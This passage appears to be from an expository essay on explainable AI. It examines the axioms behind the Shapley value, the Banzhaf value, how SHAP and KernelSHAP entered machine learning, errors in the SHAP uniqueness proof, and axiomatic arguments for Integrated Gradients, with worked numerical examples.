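Symmetry and the null player axiom have the clearest connection to fairness. Airiau calls it desirable that interchangeable players receive equal payoffs and that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. But the null player axiom is open to question. Moretti and Patrone mention a largely unexplored alternative in which each newcomer shares its marginal contribution with the players already present. A null player who arrives early would then profit from later arrivals, which some people might consider generous rather than unfair. If everyone present received an equal share, the two-feature network would give (1, 0.5).

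Completeness is closer to a rule of accounting. It ensures that the payoffs divide the whole amount, but does not say who deserves what.

The uniqueness proof relies most on additivity, which is also the hardest axiom to justify on grounds of fairness. Serrano writes that it has less normative content than the other axioms and is "simply a mathematical property" that keeps the solution easy to compute. Moretti and Patrone consider it the most debatable of Shapley's conditions. They observe that such axioms are key because they extend a solution from a few simple cases to a much broader class.

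There are two common arguments for the additivity axiom. Airiau points out that it is natural when players share costs, because the cost of a joint service is the sum of the costs of the separate services. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, uses an average instead of a sum. If the players will play one of two games, each with probability one half, a player's value beforehand should be the average of its values in the two games.

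The main argument against additivity is that people may behave differently when two games are combined. Moretti and Patrone trace an early version of this doubt to Luce and Raiffa in 1957, who treated the value as a scheme for an arbitrator, which was not Shapley's interpretation. The problem can arise with just three players. In one game, players 2 and 3 can earn 1 together and player 1 adds nothing. In another, players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together and player 3 adds nothing. The natural divisions are (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), so by additivity the combined game must give (1/2, 1, 1/2). But in the combined game, players 1 and 3 can together leave player 2 with nothing unless it accepts less. An arbitrator might reasonably prefer to give everyone 2/3.

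This objection is weaker for a network because input features do not bargain, but that alone does not make additivity a good requirement for explanations.

Another worry is that additivity uses many games that nobody is playing to determine how to divide the payoff of one game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) reduces this worry by proving that the axioms still determine the Shapley value when we apply them to a much smaller class of games. This class contains the subgames of v, in which only some of the players take part, and the games we can build by adding and subtracting them.

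Hart describes an approach, developed with Mas-Colell, that needs only v and its subgames. It assigns each game one number P, called its potential, with P = 0 for the game without players. A player's payoff is the amount by which P falls when that player leaves, and the only requirement is that these payoffs add up to the total. In the two-feature network, the potential is 1 with only x1 and 0 with only x2. With both features, the payoffs must add up to 1.5, so (P − 0) + (P − 1) = 1.5 and P = 1.25. The payoffs are therefore 1.25 − 0 = 1.25 for x1 and 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 for x2, which match the Shapley value.

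However, additivity imposes no constraint if the class of games is too small to contain the sums of its games. In a voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a law and 0 if it cannot. The sum of two voting games is not a voting game, because the coalition of all players is worth 2. Moretti and Patrone explain that the four axioms therefore do not uniquely determine the Shapley value for voting games, and that Dubey restored uniqueness in 1975 by replacing additivity with a similar condition on the maximum and minimum of two games.

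### Young's theorem

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982; published as an article in 1985) replaces additivity and the null player axiom with a single condition, strong monotonicity. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, strong monotonicity requires its payoff to be at least as large in v as in w. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

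If a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's payoffs must also be the same. A player's payoff therefore depends only on its own marginal contributions, a property called marginality. The proof uses only marginality, completeness and symmetry.

The null player axiom follows. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, all players are interchangeable and the total is zero, so each receives zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as it would in this game, all of them zero, so it also receives zero.

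The rest of the proof is by induction, which for unrestricted games can be on the number of non-zero dividends. For example, the two-feature network has two non-zero dividends, 1 for x1 alone and 0.5 for the pair. Removing the first leaves a simpler game in which x1 and x2 produce 0.5 together and nothing alone. The marginal contributions of x2 are the same in both games, 0 when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins second, so by marginality it receives the same payoff in both. Symmetry and completeness give x2 a payoff of 0.25 in the simpler game, so it also receives 0.25 in the original. By completeness, x1 receives the remaining 1.25.

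In a larger game, the same argument determines the payoff of every player who is missing from at least one coalition with a non-zero dividend. Any players who belong to every such coalition are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

Young writes that marginality "seems only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself" (the dummy axiom is another name for the null player axiom). Hart calls it surprising that the three conditions imply additivity. But marginality excludes some plausible rules. Suppose that x1 contributed 2 on its own instead of 1, and the pair were worth 2.5 instead of 1.5. x2's marginal contributions would not change, but the rule that divides the total in proportion to the drops would raise x2's payoff from 0.375 to about 0.42.

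Young's theorem does not resolve the arbitrator's objection. In the three-player example, player 1's marginal contributions are the same in the combined game as in the game where it earns 1 together with player 2, so by marginality it must receive 1/2 in both. An arbitrator who prefers to give everyone 2/3 therefore has to reject marginality as well as additivity. The theorem is still an improvement, because it is easier to judge whether payoffs should depend only on a player's own contributions than whether they should add up across games.

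None of these results helps to choose the game. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that the axioms govern only how a rule combines the coalitions' values, so no rule can make up for a badly chosen value function.

### The Banzhaf value

Many rules become possible without completeness. The best known is the Banzhaf value, which gives the same weight to every coalition that a player could join:

β_i = (1/2^(n−1)) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

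The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. With two players it equals the Shapley value, because each player has only two coalitions to join and both rules weight them equally. With three players, the payoffs may not add up to the value of the full coalition. For example, in a game that pays 1 only if all three players join, each player changes the outcome in only one of the four coalitions it could join. The Banzhaf value weights these four equally, so each player receives 1/4 and the payoffs add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

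The Banzhaf values can also add up to too much. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 48 seats each, four have one seat each, and 51 votes pass a law. The Shapley value is 0.3 for each large party and 0.1 for each small one. The Banzhaf value is 0.5 for each large party and 0.1875 for each small one, so the six values add up to 1.75 instead of 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.286 and 0.107, which still differ from the Shapley values. Rescaling would also break additivity, because each game would need its own scaling factor.

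Weber, in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, objects that the Banzhaf value implies that players hold incompatible beliefs about how coalitions form. With three players, for example, each would expect to join last with probability 1/4. But exactly one must join last, so the three probabilities should sum to 1. Under the Shapley value, each player expects to join last with probability 1/3, so their beliefs are consistent.

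## How did the Shapley value enter machine learning?

Statisticians were dividing credit among a model's inputs long before anyone needed to explain a deep network, and some of them used Shapley's rule without knowing it. Machine learning researchers later adopted the rule for a different purpose, to explain single predictions. A 2017 paper made it popular.

### Dividing the fit of a regression

A linear regression predicts an outcome from several variables, called predictors. Statisticians measure its fit by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for. They often want to know how much each predictor contributes to R², which is hard to say when the predictors are correlated. Suppose R² is 0.5 for a regression on income alone, 0.4 on education alone and 0.6 on both. Income adds 0.5 to R² if we include it first, but 0.2 if we include it second. For education,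 the figures are 0.4 and 0.1.

In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging over the orders, which gives income 0.35 and education 0.25. According to *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026), Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning, an extension of this idea, amounts to using the Shapley value. The predictors are the players, and v(S) is the R² of a regression on only the predictors in S.

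In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) turned to game theory to rank predictors reliably even when strong correlations among them distort the coefficients and make useful predictors seem to reduce the fit.

This work fits a new regression for every subset of predictors and describes a model's fit to a whole dataset. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) contrasts it with later "local" methods, which divide up a single prediction.

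### Explaining single predictions

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, wanted a method that works for any classifier, so that users wouldn't have to learn a new kind of explanation when they switched to a better model. Existing general methods varied one feature at a time, as occlusion does. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed that this makes both values in the logical expression "1 OR 1" seem irrelevant, as when occlusion gave both features of max(x1, x2) a score of zero.

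They looked at every subset of the features instead. In their game, v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their values and the others take every possible combination of values, minus the average prediction when all the features vary. For 1 OR 1, the average when both features vary is 3/4, because three of the four combinations give 1. Fixing either or both features at 1 raises the average to 1, so v(S) is 1/4 for every non-empty subset S.

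They then split v into interaction dividends and shared each dividend equally among the values involved, reasoning that the interaction would not exist without all of them. The dividends here are 1/4 for each value alone and −1/4 for the pair, so each value scores 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. They proved that these scores are Shapley values only after defining them this way.

An earlier version of the method retrained the classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 version needs only the trained model, and it saves time by sampling random joining orders and random values for the absent features. In one example, the method explains two models' predictions for the same Titanic passenger, a woman travelling third class. A neural network predicted a lower chance of survival than a simpler classifier did, and the scores showed that the network penalized third class more heavily. The method was slow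 with many features, and a single explanation could take more than an hour on a medical dataset with 279 of them.

### Auditing automated decisions

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) wanted to help people detect discrimination. Suppose a moving company screens applicants with software whose inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, so if the software rejects most women, an auditor needs to know which input it used. Datta and colleagues proposed replacing an input with a random draw from the data, independently of the other inputs. If the software ignores gender, randomising gender doesn't change its decisions, even if gender is strongly correlated with who gets hired.

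But randomising one input at a time often shows no effect. They trained a classifier to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input influenced the prediction. So they measured the influence of randomising sets of inputs together, and used the Shapley value to turn these measurements into one score per input. They took the idea from research on voting power, which is how much one voter contributes to a decision that needs many voters.

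They justified the choice with Young's theorem because they thought additivity made little intuitive sense for influence. It would imply, for example, that doubling the quantity under study doubles every input's influence. But Young's conditions imply additivity, so using his theorem doesn't avoid it. The example is also weak, because completeness already requires the total influence to double.

### The SHAP paper

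By 2017 there were many attribution methods, and it was unclear how they were related or when to prefer one over another. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tried to answer both questions with a framework called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They had begun the work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which extended Štrumbelj's method.

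They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. Let z_i be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. An additive feature attribution method is one whose explanation has the form

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z_i

where φ_i is the score of feature i and φ_0 is a constant. They placed six methods in this class:

- LIME, which fits such a function directly
- DeepLIFT, whose scores are meant to add up to the change from the baseline
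- LRP, which they treat as DeepLIFT with every unit's reference activation set to zero
- Shapley regression values, based on the work of Lipovetsky and Conklin
- Shapley sampling values, from Štrumbelj and Kononenko
- Quantitative input influence, from Datta and colleagues

It is easy to qualify for this class, because any list of scores defines a function g. DeepLIFT's scores of (1, 0.5) for the two-feature network correspond to g = z1 + 0.5z2, which predicts an output of 0.5 when only x2 is present. The network's actual output is 0. The argument for Shapley values therefore rests on three further properties:

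- Local accuracy: when all the input's features are present, g equals f(x). If φ_0 is the output with every feature absent, this is the same as completeness.
- Missingness: a feature that is already missing from the input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its score does not fall. This is Young's strong monotonicity.

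Missingness differs from the null player axiom because it concerns the input instead of the model. A word that doesn't occur in a film review is missing from it, while a word that occurs but never affects the output is a null player. Lundberg and Lee needed missingness only to fit the game theory to their setting, and all six methods already satisfy it.

Their theorem states that, once we fix how the model handles absent features, exactly one explanation in the class has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. They concluded that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency.

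For their own value function, they chose the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. This is hard to calculate, so they also allowed two simplifications. One assumes that the features are independent. The other also assumes that the model is linear, so the software can set absent features to their average values.

### The regression behind KernelSHAP

LIME's designers chose the weights for its variations of the input by judgment. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the fit return Shapley values. With n features, a coalition of size s needs the weight

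π(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The fit must not include a penalty. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which means that g has to match both of their values exactly.

We can check this on the glove game, where player 1 owns the only left glove and players 2 and 3 own a right glove each. With three players, π is 1/3 for sizes 1 and 2, so the six coalitions of those sizes count equally. Matching the empty coalition makes φ_0 zero, and matching the full coalition makes the scores add up to 1. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so they have the same score, b, and player 1 has 1 − 2b.

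| Coalition | Value | Prediction of g | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 1 − 2b | (1 − 2b)² |
| {2} and {3} | 0 | b | b² each |
| {1, 2} and {1, 3} | 1 | 1 − b | b² each |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 2b | 4b² |

The errors add up to (1 − 2b)² + 8b², which is smallest when b = 1/6. The scores are therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the Shapley value.

To see why this works in general, compare two features i and j. At the best fit, φ_i − φ_j is a weighted average of the differences

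v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

over all coalitions T that contain neither feature. If T has t members, its weight is proportional to π(t + 1). The Shapley values of i and j also differ by a weighted average of these terms, with weights of t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. Since π(t + 1) is always (n − 1)/n times this number, the two averages are equal. The fitted scores therefore differ from each other by the same amounts as the Shapley values do, and they have the same total, so they are the same scores.

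The weights are very uneven when there are many features. With 15 features, a coalition of one or 14 features has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven. LIME, by contrast, gives high weight only to coalitions close to the full input.

While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that a 1988 work in econometrics contained a formula equivalent to their regression. Their contribution was to connect it with LIME. KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of all the features at once.

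### The user studies

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match the way people assign credit. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to divide the output of a simple model among its inputs.

In the first study, 30 people saw a model that computes a sickness score. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom contributes 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1. In the second study, 52 people read about three men who earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split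 the $4 that either could have earned alone, and the first man also gets the last dollar, which only he could have earned.

Lundberg and Lee compared the participants' most common answer with the scores from each method, and SHAP matched it much more closely than LIME or DeepLIFT did. However, the most common answer doesn't show how many people gave it. The first study is also weak evidence for the Shapley value in particular, since any rule that satisfies completeness and symmetry gives each symptom 1. The second is more informative because the men played different roles.

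Both studies concern how to share credit in a game that the participants fully understood. They give some support to Shapley's way of dividing a total, but they can't show that SHAP is faithful to a deep network, where it is unclear which game to use.

A third experiment used a network that classifies digits. For 20 images of an 8, the researchers removed the 20% of pixels that each method selected as best for turning the 8 into a 3. Methods closer to Shapley values changed the network's odds more. This is a deletion test, so the altered images may have affected the result.

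### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem selects one attribution for each value function, but it doesn't select the value function. The works that Lundberg and Lee built on had used several:

| Work | What it divides | How it leaves features out |
|---|---|---|
| Lipovetsky and Conklin | R² for a whole dataset | Fits a new regression without them |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko | One prediction | Averages over all their possible values equally |
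| Datta and colleagues | One decision, or a statistic such as a gap between groups | Draws their values at random from the data |
| Lundberg and Lee | One prediction | Takes the expected output given the other features |

The choice of value function matters even for 1 OR 1. Each input gets 1/8 with the value function of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, but 1/2 if absent features are set to a baseline of zero. Both results are Shapley values and satisfy all the Shapley axioms.

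The theorem also doesn't show that the other methods in the class come close to Shapley values. Methods in the same class can give very different scores, although Lundberg and Lee present SHAP values as a measure that "various methods approximate". The Shapley value for the two-feature network is (1.25, 0.25) with a zero baseline. DeepLIFT gives (1, 0.5), and LRP-ε gives (0, 0), which violates local accuracy. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's scores could differ significantly from SHAP values.

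Ancona and colleagues compared exact Shapley values with the scores from faster methods on a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. Calculating the exact values took 262,144 runs of the network for each of 100 test cases. From this and two larger experiments, they concluded that methods based on backpropagation, such as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, are fast but approximate Shapley values only coarsely.

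DeepSHAP, which the 2017 paper introduced, has a similar problem. It calculates Shapley values for small parts of a network and combines them using the chain rule, which gives the gradient of one function applied to the output of another. Ancona and colleagues point out that the chain rule doesn't hold for Shapley values in general.

DeepSHAP's scores can depend on how a network arranges its calculation, even when the function is the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrate this with the product x1 × x2 × x3, where every feature is 1 and every baseline is 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x3 and splits the other half between x1 and x2. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets half instead, and x2 and x3 split the rest.

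### An error in the proof

Young's theorem also requires symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee left out. They wrongly claimed to have proved that symmetry was redundant in their setting. The rule that always lets x1 join first is a counterexample. It violates symmetry but satisfies completeness, and therefore local accuracy, and we can define it to give missing features zero. It is also consistent, because each score is the feature's marginal contribution to one particular coalition, which can't fall if none of the feature's marginal contributions fall. Sundararajan and Najmi published a counterexample of this kind.

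Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives another and identifies the mistake. The original proof assumes that swapping two features also swaps their scores, but symmetry is needed to guarantee this. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* also notes that the proof assumes the names of features don't matter. Names can matter if an explanation is meant to use outside knowledge. For example, someone who knows that age affects blood pressure, and not the reverse, might want age to join first.

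Van Batenburg also found an error in the paper's formula for the scores. The formula combines the weight for a coalition without feature i with the marginal contribution for a coalition that includes i. In an example with three features, one of them missing, its scores add up to 1 instead of 2.

If symmetry is added back and applies to missing features too, it can require a missing feature to score the same as a present one, but missingness requires the missing feature to score zero. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to present features, corrects the formula, and derives the repaired theorem from Young's.

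Few people would object to fixing this by requiring that interchangeable features be treated equally. But the need for this requirement means that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to say that every other method violates local accuracy or consistency.

### The axiomatic case in 2019

Ancona and colleagues stated the case for Shapley values more directly than the SHAP paper did. They wrote that most attribution methods lack strong theoretical foundations, which raises doubts about their reliability, and that nobody can check the scores against known correct answers. They therefore proposed to judge methods by the axioms they satisfy, and claimed that only Shapley values satisfy completeness, null player, symmetry, linearity and continuity. Continuity requires nearly identical inputs to receive nearly identical scores.

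Shapley values also satisfy implementation invariance, because they depend only on the network's outputs. Occlusion and gradient times input violate completeness, while DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance.

This argument gives a reason to replace the older methods without claiming that they approximate Shapley values on non-linear models, which is the weakest part of the SHAP paper.

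However, the claim of uniqueness is too strong. Shapley's theorem implies uniqueness for methods that use only the outputs for the 2ⁿ coalitions, but some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, also use the network's behaviour between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients can violate continuity in a ReLU network, but it satisfies all five axioms for smooth functions. For x1 × x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it gives (1/3, 2/3), while the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2).

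### Why Shapley values spread

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already cited Shapley's axioms in 2010, so the theorem alone can't explain SHAP's wide adoption. One difference was that Lundberg and Lee released software with their paper, and KernelSHAP works with any model whose outputs the user can compute. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* adds that growing computing power has made Shapley values more feasible to calculate.

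Another reason was TreeSHAP, a fast, exact algorithm for models built from decision trees, which banks and insurers often use on tables of data. Lundberg, Erion and Lee published it in 2018. It is exact only for a particular value function. Sundararajan and Najmi found its assumptions about the data unclear and asked Lundberg, who replied that it assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

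The scores are also easy to read because they have the same units as the output. In the rent example, every score is an amount of rent, so a reader can compare the scores for area and floor directly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out that completeness makes scores easier to compare between inputs and between models. Integrated Gradients has this advantage too, so the advantage doesn't explain why users in the study by Krishna and colleagues preferred KernelSHAP.

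By October 2025 the SHAP paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to van Batenburg. Papers also cite a method to criticize it, so citations are an imperfect measure of use. But even *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, which proposes a new definition of the scores to avoid known errors, calls them arguably among the most widely used methods for measuring feature importance.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe Shapley values as the de facto standard for feature attribution. They tested eight versions with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. The explanations made the participants more confident in their decisions, but no version made those decisions more accurate.

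## Do axioms single out one method?

In 2017, the year of the SHAP paper, Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients and claimed that a set of axioms singles it out, as another set does Shapley values. The two sets of axioms are nearly the same, but the methods give different scores for the two-feature network.

### Two requirements that older methods break

Sundararajan and colleagues began with an axiom they call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient violates this in a saturated network. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution violate it as well, for example in this network:

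A(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

Let the baseline be (3, 0) and the input (3, 1). Raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the signal passed back to ReLU(x2) is negative, so both methods discard it and give x2 a score of zero.

Their other axiom is implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. Training can settle on either of two sets of weights that produce identical outputs, and they consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which one it reaches. They compare network A with

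B(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

If x1 is at least 1, the expression inside the outer ReLU is the same in both networks. If x1 is below 1, that expression is never positive in either network, so both output zero. The networks therefore agree on every input. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues report these scores:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
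|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of the ReLUs. In network A, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output goes from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1/2, which halves the contributions of 3 from x1 and −1 from x2. In network B, the inner ReLU turns x1's change of 3 into a change of 2, and the outer ReLU has an average slope of 1, so it leaves the contributions unchanged.

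The LRP scores in the table come from a version that assigns no relevance to biases. LRP-ε, which assigns some relevance to biases, gives (3, −1) for both networks, the same as gradient times input. LRP-ε therefore passes this test, but its scores add up to 2 while the output is 1. The Shapley value is (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

Implementation invariance suits people who only want to know how a network's output depends on its input. Someone who wants to know how the network reaches that output, step by step, might want different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, so they don't have to accept the axiom.

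### Adding up slopes along a line

Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Saturation is no longer a problem, because the line also passes through the region where the output is still rising.

In the two-feature network, the gradient is (2, 1) on half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), between t = 1/3 and t = 5/6, and zero on the rest. The average gradient is therefore (1, 0.5), which equals the scores because each feature changes by 1. The Shapley values are (1.25, 0.25). Both pairs add up to 1.5.

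Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(t) be the network's output at point t on the line. By the chain rule,

h′(t) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i

If we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and the right side becomes the sum of the scores.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a gap in the original version of this proof, which assumed only that f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Those assumptions are too weak, because Cantor's staircase satisfies both and rises from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. They repaired the proof for functions whose rate of change has an upper limit, provided that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the line.

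The first condition holds for ReLU networks, but the second can fail, and then even Integrated Gradients can depend on the implementation. For max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x1 = x2 along the whole line, so the gradient does not exist anywhere on it. Software usually treats the slope of ReLU at zero as 0. As a result, x2 gets all the credit if the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and x1 gets all of it if the network uses ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1.

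Software approximates the integral by averaging over a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. Users can check the result by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the correct value. If the two-feature network is sampled at only five points, t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, three of them fall in the sloping region. The scores are then (1.2, 0.6), which add up to 1.8 instead of the correct total.

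The method also helped the researchers find a flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which led the researchers to discover that the network's architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Whole features or small pieces

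A straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. Along any path, we can score each feature by adding up the function's slope in that feature times the feature's movement. For the function x1 × x2 and a path that rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that x1's score is the area under the path and x2's score is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature 1/2, but a path that bends towards one corner of the square gives one feature a higher score than the other.

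We can also get the Shapley value from paths. If we raise x1 to its final value and then raise x2, we follow two edges of the square, and each feature's score is its marginal contribution in that order. With n features, the Shapley value is the average of these scores over n! paths, one for each order.

Integrated Gradients is the result of applying Shapley's idea to much smaller players. Suppose that we cut each feature's change from 0 to 1 into equal pieces, let the pieces join in random order as separate players, and then add up the Shapley values of each feature's pieces. The two-feature network gives:

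| Pieces per feature | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 0.5 |

With many pieces, a random order almost always adds both features at about the same rate, so the input stays close to the straight line. The limit as the number of pieces grows is the Aumann-Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed in a 1974 book on games with infinitely many players who each have a negligible effect. Economists use it to share the cost of a project among people who demand different amounts of it, treating each tiny unit of demand as a player.

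Ancona and colleagues question whether this model suits networks with a limited number of features, where a single feature may have a large effect. Their doubt seems justified when a feature can't change gradually. A person either has or has not been bankrupt, so we learn little about anyone's loan from the network's response to a value in between. When a feature is a quantity such as income, intermediate values are meaningful, and it is less clear why we should ignore them, as the Shapley value does.

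In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) illustrate the difference between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients with x1¹⁰⁰ × x2, where both features go from 0 to 2. The Shapley value splits the output equally because the output is zero if either feature is absent. Integrated Gradients gives x1 100/101 of the output and x2 only 1/101, in proportion to how many times each feature appears as a factor in the product. They call the equal split naive and the other equitable. But the equal split correctly reflects what happens when a feature is missing, so this example doesn't show which method is better.

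### Two uniqueness claims

In the original argument for Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the null player axiom and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two years later, Ancona and colleagues claimed that Shapley values are the only method that satisfies almost the same axioms plus continuity.

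The claims seem to contradict each other because their axioms share names but apply to different things. Shapley's theorem concerns rules that turn a table of coalition values into scores. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, x1 × x2 and x1 × x2² produce the same table, the unanimity game for the pair, so each feature must receive 1/2 in both cases.

Integrated Gradients uses the whole function, which makes the symmetry axiom much weaker. The axiom applies only if swapping the two variables never changes the function's output, and if both features have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Swapping the variables does change x1 × x2², so the axiom allows Integrated Gradients to give them unequal scores, (1/3, 2/3). The uniqueness proof for the Shapley value fails here because a function whose table is a unanimity game need not be symmetric in its variables.

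The null player axiom also becomes weaker, since it now guarantees a zero score only to features that the function ignores everywhere. At (1, 1), the output of x1 × x2 × (1 − x2) is zero for all four combinations of present and absent features, so the Shapley value is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (1/6, −1/6), because the output rises and then falls along the line from the baseline to the input. These scores would mislead a user who wants to know the effect of removing features.

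Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in a remark that the Shapley value satisfies all their axioms if a method may average over several paths. Only the restriction to a single path excludes the Shapley value, and no axiom about fairness or faithfulness requires that restriction. They preferred a single path partly because it takes less computation. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, adding the pixels in even one random order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

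### Corrections to the original claim

Both parts of the argument for Integrated Gradients also had errors. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) examined the claim about path methods, which relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing costs. In Friedman's setting, the total cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition holds for neural networks, whose outputs can fall when an input increases.

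Without these conditions, the axioms allow paths that double back. For x1 × x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path can first go once around the square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then straight to the input. The loop adds 1 to x2's score and subtracts 1 from x1's, which changes the scores from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5). They still add up to 1, and the method also satisfies linearity, the null player axiom and implementation invariance. But x1's score is negative, even though raising x1 never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

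Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such paths with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. This axiom requires that no feature have a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. They proved that a method for smooth functions satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the null player axiom exactly when it is an average over monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction.

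Their proof reduces the problem to Friedman's. A smooth function on a bounded region has bounded slopes, so adding a sufficiently steep linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. Every monotone path gives the linear function the same scores, so by linearity we can subtract them afterwards. The result extends to networks with ReLUs if almost none of the paths run along the kinks.

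This is the most informative of the uniqueness results because it shows that the widely accepted axioms narrow the choice only to averages over monotone paths. That family includes the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, and the rule that always raises x1 first.

Even non-decreasing positivity is debatable when the inputs are the activations of units inside a network. *Interpretability*, a forum post in favour of Integrated Gradients, mentions recent work that applies the method to internal features. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that an internal activation may rise and then fall as the network's input moves along a straight line. Conductance, an existing method, attributes the output to internal units along the path their activations follow, so non-monotone paths can be useful.

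Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim about symmetry. The original proof considered only a baseline with all features at 0 and an input with all features at 1. In that case, symmetry forces every feature to move at the same rate. But the axiom imposes no condition on two features with different values in the input or the baseline, so the path may curve in those cases. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight when the axiom applies and curved otherwise.

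They admit that their example is artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line because of it. A less artificial example appeared the same year in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which proposed a method that adapts its path to the network to reduce noise, and proved that the method preserves symmetry.

### What it takes to single out Integrated Gradients

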